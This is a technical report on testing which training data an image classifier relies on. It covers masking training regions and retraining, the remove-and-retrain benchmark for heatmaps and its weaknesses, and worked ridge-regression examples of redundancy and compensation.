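# Retraining networks after occluding training regions to test which training data a model relies on

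## What the test asks and the ideas it needs

Retraining after occlusion tests which parts of the training images an image classifier depends on for a particular answer. An experimenter blanks out some pixels in the training images, retrains the classifier, and checks whether its answer on an unaltered test image changes. The method is mainly useful when the cause of an answer lies in the training data and is not visible in the test image.

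Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, built a case of this kind. They added a red square to the corner of the training images that showed sheep and left the test images unchanged. The trained network often misclassified sheep without the square as cows. Masking parts of a test image cannot reveal the cause, because the red square is not in that image. Masking the animal may well change the prediction, but that shows only that the network uses the animal's pixels, not why those pixels count in favour of "cow".

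### Training, loss, logits and seeds

A neural network that classifies images is a long series of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in pixels and outputs one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. If the sheep logit is 2 higher than the cow logit, the probability of "sheep" is about 0.88.

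Training sets the network's weights using a loss, which measures how wrong the network is on one labelled image. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. A training program takes a small batch of images, calculates how the loss would change with each weight, adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and moves on to the next batch. Over many batches, this lowers the average loss on the training set. After training, the weights are fixed and the images are no longer used, so a red square in a training picture can affect a later answer only through the weights.

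Fine-tuning is training that starts from the weights of a network already trained on another task, usually with far more images. Bacha and George fine-tuned a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on their pictures of sheep and cows after it had learned to classify photographs from the large ImageNet collection. Masking the sheep pictures can therefore remove only what the network would learn from them during fine-tuning.

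Training also depends on chance, because the program draws random starting weights for at least some layers and shuffles the images before each pass. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different networks, which are often about equally accurate overall but may give different outputs for a particular sheep.

### Three kinds of attribution

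Attributing an output means scoring the things that went into it. Feature attribution scores the parts of the input. For an image, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, frame this as asking which pixels mattered for this prediction, and by how much. A simple method is to slide a grey square over the test image and record how much the output changes at each position. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that feature attribution happens at test time and leaves the weights unchanged. In the sheep case, such a method can at best highlight the sheep.

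Training data attribution scores whole training examples by how the prediction would change if a particular example had been different or missing. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) frames the question in roughly this way. The direct method is leave-one-out retraining, which means dropping one example, training again, and comparing the predictions. In the sheep example, attribution can identify the pictures with red squares, but it doesn't show that the square is what matters in them. Someone looking through those pictures might conclude that the wool or the grass was responsible.

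Training feature attribution (TFA) scores parts of training examples by how responsible they are for the model's answer on a given test example. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) introduced the term for text in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. They were looking for artifacts, also called shortcuts, which are patterns that go with the label in the training data but not in the task the model is supposed to learn. In one example, a classifier associates exclamation marks with toxic tweets. A list of influential training tweets would leave the reader to guess this, while TFA marks the "!" in the tweet "shut up!". They also point out that TFA can reveal a pattern that the test example does not contain, as with a sheep without a square. Bacha and George applied the idea to images, where the scores form a heatmap over a training image.

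Most TFA methods compute their scores from the finished network. They start with a score for a whole training example and calculate how sensitive that score is to each pixel in the example. This takes little compute, but it only predicts what would happen if the pixels were different, without changing any of them. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading feature attributions as causal effects, because a causal effect concerns what happens under an actual intervention. The same warning seems to apply to heatmaps on training images, where the intervention is to mask the pixels and retrain the network.

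### The effect of a training region

Let A be the training procedure, meaning everything about a run apart from the data and the seed: the type of network, the pretrained weights if there are any, the size of each step, the number of passes. Let D be the training data and r the training region under test, which may be a patch in one image or a set of patches across thousands. D′ is the same data with r masked. A(D) is the network that comes out of training on D, and x is the intact test image. Then

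effect of r on x = (output of A(D′) on x) − (output of A(D) on x).

The labels and the number of training images stay the same, and the test image x is left unaltered. Remove and retrain (ROAR), a 2019 benchmark for heatmaps, differs in that it masks the test images as well.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the output is the sheep logit minus the cow logit. The network trained with the red squares gives −1.5 for this test image, so it answers "cow". After the experimenter masks the squares and retrains, the output is +2. The effect is +3.5, which means the content of the squares had been pushing the output towards "cow". If the output were the loss on the correct label instead, the same finding would give a negative effect, so a report of an effect has to state which output it uses.

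The choice of output affects how well the test detects small changes, as well as the sign. The predicted label is the easiest output to read, but it changes only when a different class gets the highest logit. Probabilities change little near 0 and 1, so a fall in the logit gap from 8 to 5 lowers the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.993. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained hundreds of thousands of networks on random subsets of image collections to predict such outputs from the choice of training data. They recorded the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the others. They chose this over recording whether the network was right, partly because that would discard information about its confidence.

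The idea of the effect is older than TFA. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked how a model's predictions would change if a training input x were changed to x + δ and kept its label. Masking is one such change, where δ is the fill value minus the original pixel inside the region and zero outside it. Koh and Liang thought retraining for every such change would take too much computation, so they approximated the effect using derivatives at the trained weights. Many later papers also try to approximate the result of retraining. *MAGIC* (2025), for example, defines predictive data attribution as a function that is fast to compute and comes close to the output that actual training would give. The retraining test takes more computation because it actually retrains the model, but it does not depend on the quality of an approximation.

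The network A(D) varies with the random seed, so its output on x is a random quantity, and Ilyas and colleagues define it as one. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that random starting weights and the make-up of batches cause variation even in the scores from real retraining, which are supposed to be the ground truth. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat the target as the whole distribution of outputs over training runs, because some training examples can change that distribution drastically without necessarily moving its mean. For most purposes the mean is enough, and the effect is then the difference above averaged over many seeds.

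Averaging over seeds takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a leave-one-out check on a small language model that covered 50 training sequences and 50 seeds. Each seed needed one run on the full data and 50 runs with a sequence missing, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared starting weights, data order and batches, so less of the difference between them was due to chance.

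The formula also gives the effect of r only in the presence of the rest of the data. *Integrated Influence* (2025) distinguishes the information unique to a training example from the information it shares with others, and notes that leaving the example out suppresses only the unique part. The same applies to regions. If 500 sheep pictures contain a red square and the experimenter masks the square in one of them, the network can still learn the same thing from the other 499, so the effect will be close to zero.

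A small effect from occluding one region is weak evidence that its content does not matter, because the same content may also be available elsewhere in the training set. Ilyas and colleagues studied the effect of removing whole images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They describe a test picture of a plane against a blue sky. The model's output hardly varies as long as enough similar pictures remain in the training set, so no single picture gets much weight even if their total effect is large. Yet for about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, they could make models misclassify the image by removing fewer than 200 training images (0.4% of the set) chosen for that test image.

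### What this model relies on, and what the procedure needs

Someone who runs this test usually wants to know why one particular network, the original model, gave the answer it did. But the formula compares two networks, and at most one of them is the original model. This makes it easy to confuse what the original model relies on with what models trained this way need from the data.

Suppose that the training sheep carry a red square and also, by accident, all stand in front of a wooden fence. The test sheep has neither. The original model has learned to identify sheep by the square, so it classifies the test sheep as a cow because the square is missing. The experimenter masks every square and retrains. The new network learns to use the fence instead, and makes the same mistake because the fence is missing. The measured effect of masking is therefore about zero. The experimenter can correctly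 conclude that networks trained this way do not need the squares to make this mistake, but would be wrong to conclude that the original model did not rely on them.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. Nine in ten seeds might produce a network that uses the square, while the original model came from one of the other seeds and uses the fence. The average effect of the squares would then be large, but the squares would not explain the original model's error.

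*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of reliance on a statistical variable. Model reliance is measured on one fixed model. The variable is scrambled so that it carries no information about the outcome, and the resulting loss is divided by the normal loss. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. Algorithm reliance is measured by the common practice of fitting a model twice, with and without the variable, and comparing the losses. The paper argues that this doesn't measure how much either model relies on the variable, and names it after the fitting algorithm because that is what the two models have in common. The difference between the measures matters because many models may predict about equally well while using different information, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect.

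Occluding training regions and retraining measures algorithm reliance, but only on the training side. Model reliance has no direct counterpart here. An experimenter can scramble a variable and feed the result to a fixed model, but can't undo the model's earlier training on images that contained a red square. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) face the same obstacle in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. They consider retraining the natural way to measure contribution, meaning how much a training example adds to the model through training. When only the finished model is available, they see no clear way to determine contributions, so they propose measuring sensitivity instead. They train the finished model further, once on all the data and once without the example, and average the difference in output over the random elements of the further training.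 This stays closer to the particular model, but it measures how easily the model changes now rather than what the example contributed during the original training.

Which of the two questions matters depends on the purpose. A team about to clean a dataset and train a new network wants to know what the procedure needs, and the formula is the right quantity for that. An auditor explaining a decision that a deployed network has already made wants to know about that network, and the effect is only indirect evidence about it. The strength of that evidence depends on how consistent the runs are. If nearly every network trained on D classifies the test sheep as a cow, and nearly every network trained on D′ classifies it correctly, then the squares caused the original model's error unless that model is an unusual exception. If the runs on D disagree with each other, the average gives little evidence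 about any one of them.

### The steps in order

The experimenter chooses the training regions to test, ideally predicting how masking them will affect the output on the test image. They then mask these regions by replacing the pixels with a fill value, and retrain the network by the same procedure over several seeds. Control runs use the same procedure, but with nothing masked or with another region of equal size and similar shape masked instead. Finally, the experimenter records every network's output on the intact test image, and credits the region with an effect only to the extent that the test runs differ from the control runs by more than the control runs differ from each other.

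## Remove and retrain as a check on heatmaps

The best-known experiments that mask training images and retrain the network were designed to compare heatmap methods, not to find which training data a model relies on. These heatmaps are feature attributions, which score each pixel by how much it matters to the network. The scores can't be checked against correct answers, because nobody knows in advance which pixels matter. The usual check was to delete the top-scored pixels from test images and measure how far the trained network's accuracy fell.

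Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018; presented at NeurIPS 2019), objected that photographs with large parts missing come from a different distribution than the photographs the network learned from. Accuracy might fall for that reason alone, whichever pixels are missing. They proposed remove and retrain (ROAR), which trains new networks on images with parts removed in the same way before measuring accuracy.

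### The procedure and the results

Hooker and colleagues used a trained ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, to compute a heatmap for every training and test image. They used each heatmap to rank the pixels in its image, then replaced the top fraction with the mean value of each colour channel. Next, they trained new ResNet-50s from random weights on the modified training images and measured their accuracy on the modified test images. Low accuracy is a good result for a heatmap method, since it suggests that the method found pixels the task needs.

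They did this for 18 heatmap methods on three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). For each method they removed the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels, and they also built a version of each dataset that kept the top pixels and masked the rest. This made 540 modified datasets, and they trained five networks on each, for 2,700 training runs in total. For comparison they used two rankings that don't depend on the network, a random one and a Sobel filter, which gives high scores to edges.

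The random ranking produced the most quoted result. Networks trained on clean ImageNet photographs reached 76.68% accuracy. When the experimenters removed a random 90% of the pixels from the test images without retraining, accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they also removed 90% from the training images and retrained, it was 63.53%, so retraining recovered 63 of the 76 points lost. A random tenth of the pixels is evidently enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, which means the pixels are highly redundant.

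The heatmaps did worse than random removal. The simplest method uses the gradient, which is how much the output would change with a small change in each pixel. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, and Guided Backprop drops negative signals as it passes the gradient back through the network. With 90% of pixels removed, the retrained networks were more accurate when any of these three methods chose the pixels than when they were chosen at random.

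| Ranking used to remove 90% of pixels | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65 | 84.54 | 76.68 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
| Sobel edge filter | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backprop | 59.76 | 75.69 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (of gradients) | 12.40 | 8.34 | 11.09 |
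| VarGrad (of gradients) | 9.23 | 15.69 | 10.41 |

*Test accuracy in per cent after retraining, from Hooker and colleagues. Lower is better for the ranking.*

Hooker and colleagues write that the three basic methods did worse than random ranking at every fraction of pixels removed. But in their ImageNet results, Guided Backprop did slightly better than random when they removed only 10% of pixels, with accuracy after retraining falling to 72.29% rather than 72.65%.

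The two methods that clearly beat random ranking both combine 15 heatmaps made from noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the 15 scores for each pixel and averages them, while VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, was among the worst. On Food 101, removing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest left accuracy at 83.14%, barely below the 84.54% on whole images. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, whereas the others removed pixels scattered more widely across the image. They left explaining this difference to future work.

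### Which network the result is about

A heatmap in ROAR describes the original model, but the accuracy comes from retrained models with the same architecture. Hooker and colleagues admit this difference and defend the benchmark by going through the possible outcomes.

If accuracy drops after removal, Hooker and colleagues consider it very likely that the original model found the removed pixels informative. If accuracy stays up, the pixels may have been of no use to the model, perhaps because it can't exploit the kind of information they hold, as when a linear model faces a non-linear relation. ROAR then correctly gives the heatmap a poor score. But accuracy can also stay up because the remaining pixels contain the same information, and in that case a good heatmap can get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues expect to detect this redundancy by removing more and more pixels, because accuracy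 should fall sharply once the last copy of the information is gone.

They tested the argument on artificial data with 16 features, of which four carry information about the label. Each data point is

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with label 1 if z > 0 and 0 otherwise.

Here z, η and ε are random draws, and a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only the first four features depend on z. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model by least squares and then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without refitting, which would make this order look good. When they refitted the model, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative four remained. They conclude that retraining exposes a bad ranking that would have looked good under the older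 check.

The formula also allows a reading less favorable to the benchmark. All 16 features share the noise term η, so a least-squares fit puts weight on the twelve uninformative features to subtract the noise from the other four. The fitted model therefore relies on the uninformative features, which is why its accuracy falls without them. After refitting, the new model cancels the noise using the four informative features alone. Retraining correctly identifies which features are informative but wrongly implies that the original model didn't use the rest. The example meant to validate the benchmark therefore also shows the difference between algorithm reliance and model reliance.

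The defence is strongest when accuracy drops a lot. The original model reached high accuracy on the same data, so if no model trained without certain pixels can match it, the original model probably used some of them. This is evidence about the pixels, but it doesn't show that a larger drop means a heatmap describes the original model more accurately, which ranking heatmap methods requires.

### A better score with no information about the network

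*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) gives a small counterexample to that step. Suppose an image has two pixels, each set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip, and the label is the value of the first pixel. There are two equally likely cases for what the network and heatmap method treat as important. In one, the heatmap is (2, 1), which ranks the first pixel higher. In the other, it is (1, 2). The heatmap shows which case holds, so it carries one bit of information about the network.

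In this example, removing half the pixels with ROAR means setting the top-scored pixel to 0. With the heatmap (2, 1), ROAR removes the first pixel. The second pixel carries no information about the label, so the best retrained classifier is right half the time. With (1, 2), ROAR removes the second pixel, and the retrained classifier is always right because the first pixel still identifies the label. The average accuracy over the two cases is 75%.

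A fixed rule that uses only the two scores can then replace the first score with their sum and the second with their sum minus 0.5. Both (2, 1) and (1, 2) become (3, 2.5), so the processed heatmap carries no information about the network. ROAR now always removes the first pixel, and accuracy is always 50%. Because ROAR treats lower accuracy as better, the processed heatmap gets a better score than the original.

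If the network relies on the second pixel, it is a poor network, but (1, 2) is an accurate heatmap of it. ROAR still gives this heatmap the worst possible score, because the retrained network uses the data better than the original did.

The example rests on the data processing inequality. If a procedure uses only the heatmap, and not the network, the image or the label, its output can't contain more information about the network than the heatmap did. Smoothing is such a procedure, so when it improves a heatmap's ROAR score, the improvement can't come from added information about the network. The two-pixel case proves only that such an improvement is possible, and it depends on the processing rule happening to rank the informative pixel first. A rule that ranked the second pixel first would have raised accuracy to 100%. Experiments are needed to find out how often processing improves the scores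 of real heatmaps.

### The effect of smooth masks

Song and colleagues applied remove and retrain (ROAR) to nine kinds of heatmap, including random and edge-filter baselines, before and after smoothing each map. They removed 10, 30 or 50% of pixels from images in CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CUB-200 (200 bird species), which gave 81 comparisons. Gaussian smoothing, which replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of the 81. Replacing each pixel's score with the highest score in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood lowered it in 74.

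These counts show the direction of the change but not its size, which was small in some cases. Comparisons that share a dataset and a network are also not independent evidence. Results were inconclusive for Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already smooth because they come from a coarser grid inside the network. Still, a bias in the same direction in more than 90% of comparisons is hard to attribute to chance.

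The likely cause is easier to see with masks that don't involve a heatmap. On CUB-200, Song and colleagues removed the same share of each image as either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle.

| Share of image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scattered pixels | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, one rectangle | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

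At 50% removal the difference is 43 percentage points, although neither mask has anything to do with the network. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are alike, so the network can work out much of a scattered missing pixel from the pixels next to it, while the middle of a large rectangle has no surviving neighbours. (The CUB-200 networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so these runs are not ROAR in its strict form.)

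This gives another possible explanation for the original ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, and a mask that covers a connected area destroys more information than a scattered one, however the mask was chosen. Among heatmaps without added smoothing, Song and colleagues found that the smoothness of the mask alone accounted for 82 to 95% of the variance in retrained accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share removed. The two methods may still be good, because objects are connected areas and an accurate heatmap of a good classifier might well be smooth too. The ROAR score cannot separate the two explanations. Song and colleagues would keep the benchmark, but advise reporting the smoothness of the masks next to the score.

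### Later versions and substitutes

Mask shape causes a second problem when it varies with the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a task in which the label is the side of the picture an object is on, left or right. A good heatmap marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on that side. The retrained network can infer the label from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score. When they trained a network on black-and-white CIFAR-10 masks alone, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on the full images.

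Rong and colleagues' version of the benchmark, remove and debias (ROAD), fills each missing pixel with a slightly noisy blend of its neighbours, which makes the holes harder for the network to detect. To test it, they ranked the same eight heatmap methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a constant fill, the two rankings were essentially uncorrelated (−0.01). With the blended fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. The blended fill also brought the rankings with and without retraining into close agreement, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining, which cut the time for one heatmap method from about 3,900 seconds to 33. However, smooth masks still had an advantage under ROAD. When Song and colleagues repeated their smoothing experiment with it,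 Gaussian smoothing improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* and addressed the problem of redundant words. In their example, a film review reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." A classifier might need only "great", so an accurate importance score would rank "liked" near the bottom. If "great” is masked, the retrained classifier can use "liked" instead, so its accuracy stays high and the importance score wrongly looks worthless. They therefore mask 10% of the words at a time and recompute the scores from the retrained model after each step. Once "great" is masked, "liked" should move to the top and be masked next. On the artificial data with 16 features, this recursive version matched the ideal order of removal, while plain ROAR did not.

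The experiments covered eight text datasets, with two types of model and five seeds each. No scoring method was best throughout, and some methods' rankings changed completely. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Integrated Gradients did worse than random masking with one type of model and was the best method with the other. On a set of medical records with many repeated cues, only the recursive version of the test showed that plain gradients beat random masking.

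When the scores are recomputed after each retraining, the masks after the first step reflect what the retrained models rely on, not what the original model relied on. Madsen and colleagues accept this and state that their method evaluates a model architecture and cannot evaluate a specific trained model. Hooker and colleagues had already noted that some simple classifiers, which ignore part of their input, would require new scores after every retraining. They thought deep networks did not need this, and their experiments were too large to allow it anyway.

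Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, tried to stay closer to the network under study. They first reproduced the finding that common heatmaps do worse than random, and traced much of it to the sign of the scores. Many heatmaps give negative scores to pixels that count as evidence for some other class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so strongly negative pixels remain longest, and these often lie on the object and hold much information about it. This would help explain why removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest left accuracy almost intact. It also fits a side result in the original study, where squaring the scores, which discards the sign, moved the basic methods from below random to slightly above it.

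Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top pixels instead of removing them, and fine-tuning the original model on the modified images instead of training a new one. In the fastest version, they fine-tune only the last layer on a tenth of the data, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. They estimate that this is a hundred times faster than full retraining. Their evidence that it works better is partly circular, because they expected on theoretical grounds that Integrated Gradients would rank first, and they treat that ranking as a sign that the new test is sound. In the 2018 study, keeping the top pixels had distinguished between the methods much less well than removing them.

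Another approach, used in *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024), is to fine-tune a copy of the model once on randomly masked images and use that copy to compare all the heatmap methods. Because the random masks don't depend on any heatmap, the copy can't learn a link between mask shape and class. Zheng and colleagues checked the procedure by adding increasing amounts of noise to a heatmap method, so that they knew the correct ranking in advance. The procedure recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did. For text, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) adds random masking to the fine-tuning of the model that people will use, with no loss of performance on 16 datasets. The model tested is therefore the same as the model being explained.

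Researchers still use ROAR. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it to argue for a new heatmap method, which reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 30% at 50% removal, lower than with competing methods. Given Song and colleagues' results, mask smoothness needs to be checked before a drop like this counts as evidence for the method. Sarpong and Commey describe ROAR as too computationally demanding for anything but small experiments, but still rank it among the more defensible tests because it deals with the unfamiliarity of masked images.

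### From a ranking to a single prediction

ROAR and the training-region test both mask training images and retrain the network, but for different reasons. In ROAR, retraining corrects for the network's unfamiliarity with masked images, and ROAD or F-Fidelity can replace it with something that takes less computation. In the training-region test, the test image stays intact, so the mask can affect the answer only through retraining, and none of the shortcuts above can replace it. Fine-tuning only the last layer, for example, would leave in place whatever the earlier layers had learned from the region.

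Testing on intact images also reintroduces, in reverse, the mismatch between training and test images that ROAR was designed to remove. A network trained on pictures with most of their pixels missing would be tested on complete pictures, which it was never trained on. This hardly matters when the masked region is a small red square in the corner of some sheep pictures, but masking large regions could change the answer whatever they contained. A control run that masks an equally large region elsewhere has the same mismatch, so it is a better comparison than a run with nothing masked.

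The control region should match the occluded region in shape as well as size. Comparing a rectangle over half of each bird picture with scattered pixels over the other half would have made the 43-point difference on CUB-200 look like an effect of content. Masks that vary with the class can also distort the result, though the error can go in the opposite direction from ROAR's. ROAR masks the test images too, so a network that has learned to identify the class from the masks stays accurate. In the training-region test, the test images are intact, so a network that has learned to recognise sheep by a grey patch finds no patch and may call a sheep a cow, as it did with the red square.

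ROAR's results for particular heatmap methods do not transfer to training feature attribution, because ROAR tests how well a method scores an image's pixels for that image's own classification. A method could fail at this but do well at training feature attribution. ROAR also evaluates a method's rankings across the whole dataset at once, though each image has its own mask. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which uses ROAR on tables of financial and census data, averages the scores over all training examples into one list, so it removes the same columns for everybody. A good result then shows that the list is useful overall, but gives no evidence about any one person's prediction.

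Likewise, accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet test images can stay the same while many individual answers change, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Someone asking about one sheep therefore needs the output on that sheep, which is harder to measure reliably. Each ROAR accuracy is an average over thousands of test images and then over five runs. The output on a single image varies from run to run and can only be averaged over those runs, so five runs may be too few to determine the effect on one prediction even when they are enough for a ROAR comparison.

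## The test worked by hand on a two-feature model

A linear model with two input features is small enough to retrain by hand, so we can compare the test's result with what the model does. Bacha and George use such a model to introduce training feature attribution. The rule to learn is y = x1 + x2. All but one of their training points have x2 = 0, so only one point carries information about the second feature. Their example is symbolic and has no masking. This report adds the masking and the numbers in the four cases below, and the last three cases use different training points.

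### The model and its attributions

The model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2. Ridge regression chooses the two weights that minimise

½ · sum of (prediction − label)² + ½ · λ · (w1² + w2²).

The number λ is a penalty on large weights, and it equals 1 below except where stated. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

(S11 + λ)·w1 + S12·w2 = T1

S12·w1 + (S22 + λ)·w2 = T2

S11, S22 and S12 are the sums of x1², x2² and x1·x2 over the training points. T1 and T2 are the sums of x1 times the label and x2 times the label over the same points.

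Masking here means setting one feature of one training point to 0 and keeping the label. Retraining from scratch means solving the equations again. The equations have exactly one solution, so the fit does not depend on a random seed, and differences between fits cannot be due to chance.

Each prediction is also an exact sum of attributions, one for each feature of each training point. An attribution is the point's label times the feature's value times a factor, which is g1 for the first feature and g2 for the second. The two factors solve the same equations, with the test point's x1 and x2 in place of T1 and T2. Because the factors depend on the whole training set, masking one feature changes the factors for all the others, and the attributions don't include this change.

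### Case 1: clean recovery

The informative point is (0, 2) with label 2, and the test point is (0, 1). The other training points lie on the x1 axis, so S12 = 0 and they don't affect w2. The second equation becomes 5·w2 = 4, which gives w2 = 0.8 and a prediction of 0.8. The prediction is below the true value of 1 because of the penalty.

The factor g2 is 1/5, so the attribution of the second feature of (0, 2) is 2 × 2 × 1/5 = 0.8. All other attributions are zero. After masking, every training point has x2 = 0, so the penalty sets w2 to 0 and the prediction falls from 0.8 to 0, a drop equal to the attribution.

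This one training feature supplied the whole prediction. The attribution and the effect of masking are both 0.8 because nothing else in the training data can affect w2, so their match here doesn't prove that attributions predict the effect of masking in general.

### Case 2: redundancy

If we add a second copy of the informative point, (0, 2) with label 2, the second equation becomes 9·w2 = 8, and the prediction for (0, 1) is 0.889. Each copy gets an attribution of 0.444, half of the prediction.

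Masking one copy gives case 1 again, where the prediction is 0.8. The prediction drops by only 0.089, a fifth of the masked copy's attribution of 0.444, because the factor g2 rises from 1/9 to 1/5 and the other copy's contribution rises from 0.444 to 0.8. Masking both copies removes the whole 0.889, ten times the effect of masking one.

The factor of ten agrees with a general result. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved for ordinary linear regression that removing all c copies of a training point has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. Here h is the point's leverage, which measures how strongly its own label affects the model's prediction for it. The result extends to ridge regression, and masking a point here is equivalent to removing it, because a point at (0, 0) has no effect on the weights. With h = 4/9 and c = 2, the formula gives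 10. The ratio grows without limit as the penalty approaches zero, and is already 82 at a penalty of 0.1. With no penalty, masking one copy changes nothing, because the other copy still fixes w2 at 1.

Masking a single copy is even less informative when there are more copies. With 500 copies, as in the earlier example of 500 sheep pictures with a red square, masking one lowers the prediction by about a millionth, and masking 499 still leaves the prediction at 0.8.

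*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) finds the same contrast in a model where a group of similar training points counts as covered while at least one of them remains. Any single point in a group of two or more has a leave-one-out effect of exactly zero. Its Shapley value, the average effect of adding it over all possible orders of adding the points, is an equal share of the group's total. In case 2, the first copy added contributes 0.8 and the second contributes 0.089, so each has a Shapley value of 0.444, the same as its attribution.

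*Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) gives an example of redundancy in a different kind of model, which predicts from the k most similar training points. If k + l training points are identical, removing l of them changes no prediction. The paper proposes measuring the importance of predefined groups of training data instead of single points.

Masking a whole group requires finding its members, and attribution scores for real networks may not help as much as the equal split in ridge regression suggests. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, each stated in 1 to 50 documents. They then measured the share of a fact's documents that a scoring method placed at the top of its ranking. For TRAK, a widely used method, the share fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with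 50. Much of the problem came from how the methods computed and averaged scores over the words of a document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, changing the loss function and scoring only the ten strongest words raised another method's share from 0.01 to 1.00, so the documents were traceable in that model even though the standard scores had missed them.

The two copies together supplied all of the prediction, but the drop of 0.089 from masking one of them would suggest on its own that it supplied a tenth. Adding the drops for both copies would suggest that they supplied a fifth.

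### Case 3: compensation

In the first two cases, no training point had both features. Now let the training points be (1, 0) with label 1 and (1, 2) with label 3. Both labels follow the rule y = x1 + x2. The equations are

3·w1 + 2·w2 = 4

2·w1 + 5·w2 = 6

and the weights are (0.727, 0.909). Masking the second feature of the second point turns it into (1, 0) but leaves its label at 3. The training set now contains the same input twice, once with label 1 and once with label 3. The equations become 3·w1 = 4 and w2 = 0, so the new weights are (1.333, 0).

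The second weight has vanished as expected, but the first has nearly doubled because the model still has to fit the label of 3 and x1 is the only feature left. Similarly, if an experimenter masks the sheep in a picture labelled "sheep", the network could still lower its loss by associating the grass with the label.

For the test point (1, 0), the original model predicts 0.727 and the refitted model predicts 1.333. The prediction rises by 0.606 even though the masked feature, x2, is zero at this point. Deleting the whole second training point, including its label, would have lowered the prediction to 0.5. Masking has the opposite effect because it keeps the label.

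The first equation gives the size of the shift. Masking leaves T1 unchanged and sets S12 to 0, so w1 rises by w2 × S12/(S11 + λ). Here the increase is 0.909 × 2/3 = 0.606, or two thirds of w2's value before masking. If the two features never occur in the same training point, S12 is zero and w1 does not change.

*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) describes the same mechanism for any number of features. Bladen, Cutler and Wisler scramble one feature in the training data, refit a linear model, and measure the increase in its error on other data. They assume that each remaining feature takes over an equal share of the lost weight, and their simulations support this. The share is zero when the features are independent. When the features are perfectly correlated, the others fully replace the lost one, so the error doesn't increase.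 Model reliance, measured by scrambling the feature in the test data without refitting, depends on the feature's weight and variance, but not directly on its correlation with the others.

Their measure averages over many data points, and in that average compensation makes a feature look less important. For a single prediction, compensation can raise, lower or cancel the measured effect. At the test point (3, 2), the original model predicts 3 × 0.727 + 2 × 0.909 = 4, and the refitted model predicts 3 × 1.333 = 4. The measured effect of masking is therefore exactly zero, although the second feature contributes 1.818 of the original model's 4.

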